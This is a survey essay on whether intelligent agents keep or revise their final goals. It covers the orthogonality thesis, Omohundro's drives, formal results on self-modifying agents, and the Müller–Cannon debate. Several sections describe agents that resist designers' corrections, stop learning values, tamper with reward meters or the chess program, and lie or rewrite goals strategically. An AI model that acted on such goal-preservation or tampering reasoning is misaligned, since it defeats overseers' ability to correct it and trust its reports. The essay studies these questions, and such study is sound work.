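# Goal stability, goal change and intelligence in artificial and natural agents

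## What counts as a goal, a change of goal and intelligence

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts in pursuit of something, such as a person, a crow, a chess program or perhaps a company. Goal stability is the extent to which an agent keeps pursuing the same things over time. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how it relates to intelligence, especially about whether changing one's goals is a sign of greater intelligence than keeping them. They also disagree about whether one stable objective, from which everything else an agent does follows, can keep producing varied and new behaviour. Both questions became more pressing once researchers began to ask what very capable AI systems would pursue, and for how long.

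A student leaves medical school after two years to study the cello. Her parents say that she has changed her goals. She might reply that she has always wanted a happy life and has found out that a career in medicine won't make her happy. Or she might say that she always wanted to be of use to people and had too narrow an idea of what that meant. All of these descriptions fit what she did, and whether we can infer anything about her intelligence from the switch depends on which of them is true.

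### Goals, policies and utility functions

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues to achieve another goal. The same goal can be both. For example, the student may want to play well because she loves playing and because it will pay the rent.

Decision theorists and AI researchers often represent an agent's goals by a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome or history a number, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. A history is the full record of what the agent has done and perceived, and a policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action after any possible history. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that a standard learning algorithm follows a single policy throughout, even though it responds differently to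 the same situation as it gains experience. This is because the policy already covers what to do after every possible experience. The student may have followed one policy too, such as "train as a doctor unless two years of it make you miserable". A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent's policy has changed, and weaker evidence that its goal has.

A top-level objective is the goal or utility function, if it has one, from which an agent derives its other goals. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* distinguishes a prescriptive utility function, which a programmer writes into a machine and the machine then maximises, from a descriptive one, which an observer draws up to summarise the agent's preferences. Armstrong notes that neural networks and human beings do not have a clear and separate utility function of the prescriptive sort.

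### Four things people call a change of goal

| What changes | What stays the same | The student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The means | Both the intermediate and the final goal | She still intends to become a doctor and moves to a cheaper university |
| An intermediate goal | The final goal | She wants a happy life, and now expects music to give her one |
| Her understanding of the goal | The final goal itself | She wants to be of use to people, and comes to see that playing for them counts |
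| The final goal | Nothing above it | She used to value healing for its own sake, and now values music in that way |

Hardly anyone disputes that intelligent agents change their means and intermediate goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, expects them to do so routinely as they learn more. The dispute is about final goals, and it is harder to settle because a new final goal is hard to tell from a better understanding of an old one. Bostrom's example of a real change is a person who decides to have a child. They may not much like children or place any particular value on the future child, but they predict that they will come to love it for its own sake. Bostrom allows that this person may already have had the final goal of becoming someone who cares about another in that way, in which case that goal did not change.

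We could ask the student whether she would give up the cello if it made her no happier than anatomy did. If she would, music was a means to happiness, and if she would carry on, it has become an end. But such questions do not always have an answer. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse that runs through a maze towards some cheese. Its goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They argue that it is generally very hard to tell an agent directed at one set of conditions from an agent directed at the same set plus one more. Similarly, the student's goal could be the cello, or music, or making something beautiful. Whether her final goal changes depends on how we describe it, since under a narrow enough description it changes with every new piece she learns, and under a broad enough one it never does.

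### Intelligence as skill, and intelligence as judgement

There is no generally agreed definition of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six, including performance on IQ tests, efficiency in learning and the ability to predict. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Chen argues that such definitions are more or less satisfactory for a purpose, and that it makes little sense to ask which is correct. Carnap had concluded that people disagreed about "probability" because they were using the word for two different concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency. Much of the disagreement about goal change also comes from using the same word for different concepts.

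One of the concepts is instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goals one has. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and distilled them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, which they identify with its policy, and μ is an environment. The set E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total reward. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about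 a thousandth as much. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else, so its score is very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off in the past would beat it. (Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable, but one can approximate it.)

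The agent's goal enters this formula only through the reward, which comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the goal is in one sense fixed, since the agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible. In a broader sense it is flexible, because anything might earn the reward, from winning a game to solving a puzzle. An agent that notices when one activity stops earning reward and turns to another will score well. But the formula has no term for the agent's choice of final goals. An agent that decided the reward was not worth having and pursued something else would get no credit for doing so, and would count as less intelligent if it then collected less reward. It follows from the definition alone that neither keeping a final goal nor replacing it is in itself a mark of intelligence.

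Other concepts of intelligence include judging ends. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence from general intelligence of the human kind, which they take to include reflecting on one's goals and revising them. If intelligence includes this, then giving up a bad goal for good reasons exercises intelligence, much as finding a flaw in one's own proof does. The ability lies in the reasoning, so someone who examined a goal carefully and kept it would also show it, while someone who changed goals at random would not.

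Recent proposals define intelligence in still other ways. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) limits intelligence to optimising within a given goal and assigns to "wisdom" the question of whether that goal is worth optimising for. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures the computing capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying any goals. Much of the first question is therefore about which word to use for which ability. No definition can settle the empirical question of whether agents that are very good at reaching their goals also tend to reconsider their final goals.

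### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the best-known claim about how intelligence and goals relate, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Under this thesis, a brilliant machine could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions that Bostrom lists. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complex motivations. Goals may belong to an agent only if they are properly connected to how it makes decisions, and that also takes processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He illustrates this with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about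 his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may well be irrational, a question on which Bostrom takes no stand, but the man could still plan impeccably. The thesis is about what is possible, and does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a machine any particular goal.

Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis but concedes that it is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are so complicated that an agent would need twenty years to check what it wanted. He therefore argues only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is simple enough to be feasible and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

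*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from goals. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This is a fair point about evolved minds, but it is a weaker objection to a claim about all possible minds, and Bostrom already expects evolved creatures, including aliens, to have the motives typical of evolved creatures. The objection would be stronger if every practicable way of building an intelligent machine resembled evolution in this respect. In any case, defenders of the separation draw a modest practical lesson from it. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) puts the thesis, training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular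 final goal.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, though people often read more into it. An agent could repeatedly change both its intelligence and its goals without contradicting the thesis, and Armstrong explicitly declines to argue that the two can vary freely over time. The conclusion that an intelligent agent will keep its goals requires a separate argument for goal preservation, which is that an agent has a better chance of achieving its present final goals if it still has them later.

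### Why "it had one goal all along" can be empty

Suppose the student's uncle says she never changed her goal, because her one aim in life was always to study medicine for two years and then take up the cello. His description fits everything she has done, and he can extend it to fit whatever she does next.

The uncle's move works for every agent. Everitt and colleagues give the general recipe. Take any policy π and define a utility function that looks only at whether the latest action a is the one π would choose after the history h:

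$$u^{\pi}(h, a) = 1 \text{ if } a = \pi(h), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

An agent that follows π now gets full utility at every step, so π is optimal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same point with a creature that only twitches, which also maximises something. If any rule that assigns numbers to histories counts as a goal, then even the most erratic agent has had one fixed goal all its life, and one fixed goal can trivially produce any behaviour, which would make both of the opening questions pointless.

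In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not reveal what the agent wants. They split behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. The student's behaviour fits a perfect planner with the uncle's made-to-measure reward, a planner that gets everything backwards with the opposite reward, and an agent that wants nothing and follows a fixed routine, all equally well. These absurd accounts are among the simplest available, because each takes little more to write down than the behaviour itself. A sensible account, with ordinary wishes and ordinary human failings, is longer. An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people want, or about how they go wrong, that the behaviour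 alone does not supply.

One such assumption is that goals concern outcomes. A trader who pays a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana ends up with a banana again and three pence less. If his utility function depends only on what he ends up with, and increases with money, he has not maximised it. A utility function over whole histories could rank this circular trading highest. But restricting goals to outcomes leaves out part of some reasonable goals, such as keeping a promise or playing a sonata well, which are about how things happen as much as how they end.

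In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead say that a system pursues a goal to the extent that assuming it does so predicts its behaviour better than chance. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to the left or the right. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. One that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero. A system also scores zero for any goal it has no power to affect, such as a mouse making the day sunny. The measure still depends on which goals the researchers allow. These scores are for getting the cheese, but if the utility function had rewarded the moves themselves, any fixed routine would have reached the maximum.

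Others want evidence from inside the agent. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, mention definitions that require a "goal-slot", a component that holds the goal the system directly optimises for. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system to test whether a mechanism stores and stabilises a goal or the system only appears to have one. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of this yields an objective measure. They think a goal-directedness score only shows how well a formal model fits the system. But a poor fit is still informative if researchers specified the model before observing the behaviour.

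Four positions on the two questions recur in the literature. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro hold that a capable agent will tend to keep its final goals while changing almost everything else. Müller and Cannon hold that a generally intelligent agent can question and may revise its ends as well as its means. Theorists of bounded rationality, who study how to decide well with limited time, information and computing power, hold that limited agents need goals firm enough to withstand constant temptation to reconsider them, but still open to revision. Others hold that a capable agent need not have a single top-level goal, so there may be no such goal for it to keep.

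## The view that a capable agent keeps its final goals

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects almost any agent that is good at getting what it wants to protect its final goals from change. He explains why with the example of a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as it can against good opponents. Its owner offers to rewrite its goals so that it will want to play checkers too. The robot works out that it would then play less chess, and it resists because chess is all it cares about when it considers the offer.

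### Judging a new goal by the old one

The argument comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) sets out the steps. Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. Once the system is powerful enough, those actions include changing its own software and hardware, which affects everything it does afterwards. More efficient algorithms would benefit it for the rest of its existence, but a subtle change to its goal may make it do badly by its present standards for just as long. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and then, through a mutation or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, acquires the goal of burning them. The agent would do more harm to its original goal than if it had stopped working.

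Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes how such an agent compares goals. In his example, a machine that wants to maximise the number of paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a criterion for judging goals, and because it has not changed its goal yet, that criterion is still the number of paperclips. It therefore asks whether keeping its goal or switching would produce more paperclips, and the answer is nearly always keeping it. The machine may understand the case for ecosystems perfectly well, but the case gives it no reason to switch unless switching leads to more paperclips.

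Bostrom restricts the argument to final goals. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips should stop stockpiling steel if aluminium turns out to make cheaper ones, because the change serves that goal. Omohundro expects powerful systems to redesign almost everything about themselves except their final goals, and doubts that engineers could prevent it. He suggests that a system given a revulsion against altering its own code might build other agents to run the altered code. Bostrom adds that advanced software agents might copy themselves, swap memories and download skills, so that little about any one of them would last except its final goals. He thinks that for such agents, keeping the goal matters more than keeping any particular body or program running.

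Omohundro calls goal preservation a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that people have good reasons to fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. On his account, an agent likewise preserves its goals as the result of a calculation, which in unusual circumstances can favor changing them.

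Bostrom also expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons. A simple agent might let its goal change because it does not foresee the consequences, while a cleverer one would foresee them and take precautions. The view therefore predicts that, other things being equal, final goals become steadier as agents become more capable. Researchers can now test this in language models. The prediction is only about what agents have reason to do, however, and an agent might see every reason to protect its goal but have no means of doing so, for example because its owners can retrain it at will.

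The argument makes two assumptions that its critics question. The first is that the agent judges proposals by a utility function or something close enough to one. Omohundro argues that a self-improving system will acquire a utility function, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources by its own standards. He says that competitors and natural selection create pressure to fix only the inconsistencies that somebody is currently exploiting, whereas a system that inspects its own design will look for all of them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also models agents as maximising expected utility, but treats this as a substantive assumption and expresses scepticism about arguments that optimisation must produce such agents. The second assumption is that the agent still has its old goal when it decides. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that drops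 the goal at that moment makes any mistake.

### Flexible goals as a symptom of confusion

Human beings are the most intelligent agents we know well, and they often change their goals. This could be a sign that revising goals is part of what intelligent agents do, as Müller and Cannon believe. Häggström instead attributes it to people's lack of clear insight into what their final goals are, if they have any. This leads them to try out one aim in life after another until something resonates, and makes them easy targets for social and cultural pressure. In his view, their flexibility "can rather be taken as a symptom of the confusion" that comes with being human, and a machine that knows exactly what it wants does not need it. Bostrom similarly suggests that people often let their values drift because they do not know precisely what those values are.

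If Häggström is right, the medical student who took up the cello had the same goal all along without knowing it, and someone with better self-knowledge would have gone straight to music college.

Häggström claims little more than that this explanation is possible. He says that human flexibility *need not* be a sign of greater intelligence, which is enough to block the inference from "people are clever and change their goals" to "clever agents change their goals". He gives no evidence that confusion is the usual cause. Even where it is, trying things out is sensible for a confused person, so the student's flexibility could be both a result of ignorance and an intelligent response to it. Häggström's own example of wholehearted human dedication is a heroin addict who robs his mother of her welfare money to pay for the next dose, and few people would take the addict's constancy as a sign that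 he knows what he really wants.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser could not come to see that ecosystems matter more by some deeper standard, and change its goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier aim, then pursue that". This is close to what the student's uncle said about her, and it is open to the same objection. The reply works better for a machine whose goal we can identify in advance, say by reading its code.

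Häggström admits "a bit of circularity" in his reply, which takes for granted that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. That assumption would be false if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to act on. He doubts that all of this holds but does not rule it out. In an earlier review, *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), he judged the objections to the theory, including those based on messy human motives, far from conclusive but serious enough to call for caution about its predictions.

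### Three agents and a bug in a chess program

Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument mathematically and asked which agents it applies to. At each step in their model, an agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function (or policy) it will have at the next step. It can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what real agents could do, but if an agent with unlimited power to rewrite itself chooses not to, one with less power will not either.

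Their main example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether it types the command depends on its value function, the rule by which it estimates how good a future would be. This rule has to specify whether the agent evaluates later events with its current utility function or the one it will have by then, and whether it expects its later self to follow its current policy or the modified one.

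We can see the difference with some made-up numbers. Suppose that the agent plays one game per step and that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. It discounts the future by a factor of 0.9, so a win at the next step is worth 0.9 now, a win at the step after that 0.81, and so on. While it cares about winning, it wins with probability 0.6. Once its utility function returns 1 regardless, it stops trying and wins with probability 0.05. If it leaves its utility function alone, it can expect

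$$0.6 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = \frac{0.6}{1 - 0.9} = 6$$

| Agent | Which utility function judges the future | Whose choices it expects | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference here | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Those of its present policy | 6 | 6 | Either |
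| Realistic | Its present one | Those of the policy it will have by then | 6 | 1.05 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. If it rewrites that function to always return 1, it will score 1 at every step even if it loses every game, for a total discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. No future can be worth more to it, and Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 14 that rewriting is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent in any environment and after any history.

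The ignorant agent judges the future by its results at chess but ignores that the command will change how it plays. It therefore expects to go on winning 60 per cent of its games with or without the command. More generally, Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent gives the same value to any two policies that differ only in the modification they make. Because it is indifferent to changing its goal, it might do so by accident, just as easily as it might damage its own circuits.

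The realistic agent also judges the future by chess, and it correctly predicts what its rewritten self will do. The current game is safe, because the new utility function takes effect only at the next step. After that the agent expects to lose nearly everything:

$$0.6 + 0.9 \times \frac{0.05}{1 - 0.9} = 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05$$

It therefore leaves the bug alone. Theorem 16 applies to any agent whose first policy is optimal by the realistic value function. Whatever policies such an agent later adopts, its actions will be as good, by its original utility function, as those its first policy would have chosen.

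The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would choose a worse action after some possible observation. The model gives every observation a nonzero probability, so adopting that policy would lower the agent's expected value, and an agent that acts optimally won't adopt it. Its next policy must therefore also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

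The theorem allows a realistic agent to rewrite its code to run faster, or to halve every number in its utility function, because neither change affects which actions it prefers. The agent may also adopt a policy under which it would act badly in situations it will never reach. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that there is an optimal policy under which the agent does not modify itself. But this is also true for ignorant agents, and an agent could still choose a different optimal policy. Theorem 16 applies to every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties between them.

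Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since such an agent by definition maximises its original utility with full knowledge of how it will behave. The results about the other two agents are more informative because they show that intelligence alone does not produce goal preservation. The hedonistic agent may be an excellent planner, and the better it is at exploring the interface, the sooner it will find the bug. Omohundro's conclusion holds for agents that foresee the effects of modifying themselves and judge those effects by their current utility function.

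One could object that the hedonistic agent keeps its real goal too, because all it ever wanted was to be satisfied. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) say something similar in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* about a machine with an internal meter of its own progress. They think that if the machine tampers with the meter instead of making progress, its goal was a high reading all along and we were mistaken about it. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot that counts its wins in a memory register. If its utility function rewards a large number in the register, the robot can increase the number without playing chess. He concludes that its designers should write the function in terms of what they want to happen in the world. Theorem 16 does not rule out this kind of cheating. The realistic chess agent will not change its utility function, but it might still alter the chessboard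 program to report wins that never took place.

### Agents that make mistakes

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent always picks the best available action, which no real agent does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens if it sometimes picks an action that is slightly worse, by up to some small amount ε. Discounting then causes trouble. A change of goal that will do its damage many steps from now looks almost harmless today, so it can fall within the margin of error. In the worst case, the agent's loss as measured t steps into its life, when the damage arrives, is

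$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, as for the chess agent, and ε is only 0.01, this reaches 10 after about 67 steps, and 10 is all the value there was to lose. Stronger discounting makes the decline faster.

This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every such agent will do so badly. They also found that slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function are much less harmful. An agent with either flaw loses some value, but its losses do not grow over time if it optimises perfectly, because it never makes a modification that looks bad to it. The agents whose final goals may drift are therefore those that reason imperfectly about the consequences of changing themselves. This fits Bostrom's expectation that greater intelligence brings steadier goals, but it also means that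 even a nearly perfect agent is not guaranteed to keep nearly the same goal.

### When changing a goal pays

Bostrom accepts that an agent may sometimes change its final goals on purpose, and lists four circumstances in which it might. If other agents can see its goals and use them to decide whether to trust it, it may make keeping its word a final goal in order to get better deals. It may change its goals to please or frustrate others who care what those goals are. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts from compassion. And if part of its utility function takes a lot of storage and will hardly ever matter, it may delete that part. Bostrom also mentions agents that must translate an old goal into new concepts when their picture of the world changes. Omohundro gives a similar but shorter list of what he calls "odd cases", which includes adding a desire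 for revenge to deter attackers.

None of these cases contradicts Theorem 16, because its assumptions exclude them all. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent's observations and utility do not depend on its modifications to itself. Nobody rewards or punishes it for having a particular goal, it has no preferences about its own goals, and storing them takes no resources. An agent that lives among others who can read its goals is in a different position. If there are many such agents, these cases may not stay unusual for long.

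Omohundro's later essay gives examples of offers and threats that might lead a system to change its goals. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. A system that has lost a war might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones rather than be destroyed, and a criminal system might agree to "rehabilitation" to stay out of prison.

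Häggström describes a more extreme case, in which a more powerful machine kidnaps the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses, but will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that it would do this under both causal and evidential decision theory, the classical theories of rational choice. It would apparently not do so under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach that some of its supporters favour partly because it is supposed to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail.

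Miller and colleagues argue that in cases like the captive's, the agent does best to change its goal rather than keep it and merely behave as an ecosystem lover would, because someone is checking the goal itself. They give three conditions that probably hold in most cases where an agent wants to change its utility function: the agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its utility function.

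Promises are the simplest example of how an agent can gain by changing its own goals. A machine offers Alice a reward for being nice to it. Once she has been nice, it has nothing to gain from paying her. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the machine ends up worse off than if it could bind itself to pay. If it visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, Alice can trust it and both gain. A good reputation would sometimes serve the same purpose, but it works less well for an agent that can rewrite itself. Such an agent could cheat once and then make itself honest to regain everyone's trust, so others have less reason to believe that it fears for its reputation. Once everyone knows that it could make itself honest, people will hold it against the agent if it does not.

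Honesty can also be a handicap. Miller and colleagues describe a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and only raids the surrounding fields if it cannot tell. A machine that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer weakness from silence, and the machine loses the castle half the time. If the attacker knows that the machine can lie, it ignores what the machine says and only raids the fields. Whether the ability to lie helps the machine overall depends on how much damage the raids do. Miller and colleagues also suggest that a paperclip maximiser that expects enemies might publicly acquire a hatred of green paperclips, so that its enemies would make green paperclips to hurt it and increase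 the total number of paperclips.

An agent can approve every change to its goals and still end up with a goal it would have rejected at the start. In another of their stories, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance in which each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because under their mixed goal the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The original paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips. It could have prevented this by adding a rule against any later change that conflicts with its original goal, but a partner has less reason to trust an agent that keeps such a rule.

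Competition could make machines change their goals even more. Suppose many machines with the same technology compete for the means of survival, any machine that falls slightly behind dies, and the machines cannot agree to limit the competition. Each may then have to give up almost all of its original utility function in favour of whatever goals best attract allies and deter enemies. Miller and colleagues think such machines might even end up with nearly the same goals, though they stress that this is only a possibility.

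Because of these exceptions, a new final goal can sometimes be evidence of great instrumental skill. A machine that understands game theory well will find more bargains in which it gains by changing a final goal, and Miller and colleagues conclude that its goals will probably come to depend on how intelligent it is. But in each of these cases the agent changes its goal because doing so serves its present goal, and it would rather have deceived the others if it could have got away with it. The original prediction of stable goals is strongest for an agent far more powerful than everyone around it, because such an agent has little to gain from these bargains.

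### The cost of a goal that resists correction

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge three drawbacks of the realistic agent, which protects its goals even when they are bad. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function and try to correct it, the agent will resist. If it learns what people value by a method that changes its utility function, it will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. And if its designers made it try unfamiliar actions to keep it from getting stuck with a false picture of the world, it may remove that habit, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

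Their theorems do not prove the first of these, since in their model only the agent can change its utility function. But the reasoning carries over easily, because the chess robot has the same reason to avoid a switch to checkers whoever rewrites its utility function.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, explains why designers cannot avoid the second problem by starting with an agent that has no values. Such an agent would have no motivation to do anything, including learning. It needs some initial values, and most values would lead it to prevent further changes to them. The problem is worse for an agent that is supposed to learn its values while it acts, because its current values guide its actions in the meantime and give it many opportunities to influence what it learns. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*,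 give the example of an agent that is meant to find out whether its task is to gather rocks or diamonds. It discovers that it can get more reward by altering its own reward function and avoiding correction. They classify preventing updates to a reward function as a form of tampering, so goal preservation can itself be a fault from the designers' point of view.

Part of the difficulty comes from what the designers have the agent learn. If learning means replacing one utility function with another, a realistic agent has reason to stop it. If the agent has one fixed goal of doing what its designers want, and learns only what that is, then learning serves the goal without changing it, and the agent has reason to continue. This won't help if the designers made a mistake in the fixed goal.

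*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead proposes converting a goal into a version that makes the agent accept updates. The method works for any goal that places no value on its own preservation. The main theorem also requires that the world respond in the same way to an agent with the original goal and to one with the converted goal, except in how likely each is to keep its goal. An agent with the converted goal can then act optimally by doing what the original agent would have done, except that it accepts the updates the original agent would have refused.

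## The view that intelligence includes revising one's ends

Omohundro describes a chess robot that works out that winning more games requires electricity, faster computers and protection from anyone who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon argue that a robot able to work this out could presumably also ask whether chess is worth playing. In their view, it makes little sense to imagine a mind that surpasses ours at every other kind of thinking but cannot question its own goals.

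### Stepping outside the game

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general solves such problems too, but as the battle changes she also has to keep working out what the problem is, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They describe her as moving between narrower and wider frames, where a frame is whatever an agent treats as relevant. An adult playing chess with a small child does the same if he lets the child win because the point was for both to enjoy the game.

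Müller and Cannon use this ability to challenge a common argument that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity. The argument assumes that such a machine would be beyond our control and that it could have any goal. They accept that a generally intelligent machine could be beyond our control and that a narrow one could have any goal, but not that both would be true of the same machine. A Go program that considers only the board will not rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and the programs that already play Go better than any human have not endangered humanity. A program that does think of robbing banks must be able to judge what is relevant in general, so they see no reason why it could not also judge its goal.

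Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. The people they criticise expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet these people apparently do not expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

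Their examples of widening the frame do not quite show a change in final goals. The general who retreats still wants to win the war, and the adult who loses to the child wanted a pleasant afternoon all along. For final goals, they rely on what people can do. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could think about it and decide to stop. They argue that anyone who denies that a superintelligent machine could do the same must claim that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, or can but would not, or would reflect but never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. They think all four claims conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

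Of the four possibilities, Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence can by definition do any kind of thinking that we can, and the last because, in AI research, an agent's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He expects that a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goals. People find it useful to look at their lives from a distance, and they seem to do so more than other animals, but he thinks how often a machine would do it may depend on its design. He defends only the third possibility, with an exception for unusual bargains and threats. The machine would reflect on its goal and then keep it, because it would compare the alternatives by the goal it already had.

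The human example therefore shows only that an intelligent agent can revise its ends, whereas Müller and Cannon want it to show that every intelligent agent would.

### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the idea that only some thoughts are "accessible" to AlphaGo+++. It could mean that the program can consider whether a thought is true, or that it can conclude that the thought is true. The program can consider every thought on the list, but it may not accept them all, and more intelligence can make acceptance less likely. For example, a cleverer agent will find it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

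Suppose the program evaluates the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If its only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, and the claim is false. We could instead define "negative utility" without reference to the program's goal, for example by how many times the killing would break the Ten Commandments. The program would then accept the claim but act as before, since following the Ten Commandments is not its goal.

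This mostly answers the charge of arbitrariness, because the program needs no barrier to keep it from thinking about ethics. It also separates thoughts that Müller and Cannon list together as supposedly inaccessible. One is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, but Omohundro expects self-improving systems to believe this, because inconsistency wastes resources. If Miller and colleagues are right about the advantages of visible honesty, the program may even come to value keeping promises. The real disagreement is about the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go. To accept it, the program would need a standard of importance other than the number of games it wins, and Müller and Cannon do not explain where it would get one.

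### When the world turns out to be different

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that an agent's growing understanding of the world can change its final goal. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can carry out its task without human guidance, but Totschnig uses the stronger sense that philosophers take from Kant, in which an autonomous agent chooses its own goal or principle. He claims only that a machine could in principle be autonomous in this way, not that anyone can build one today.

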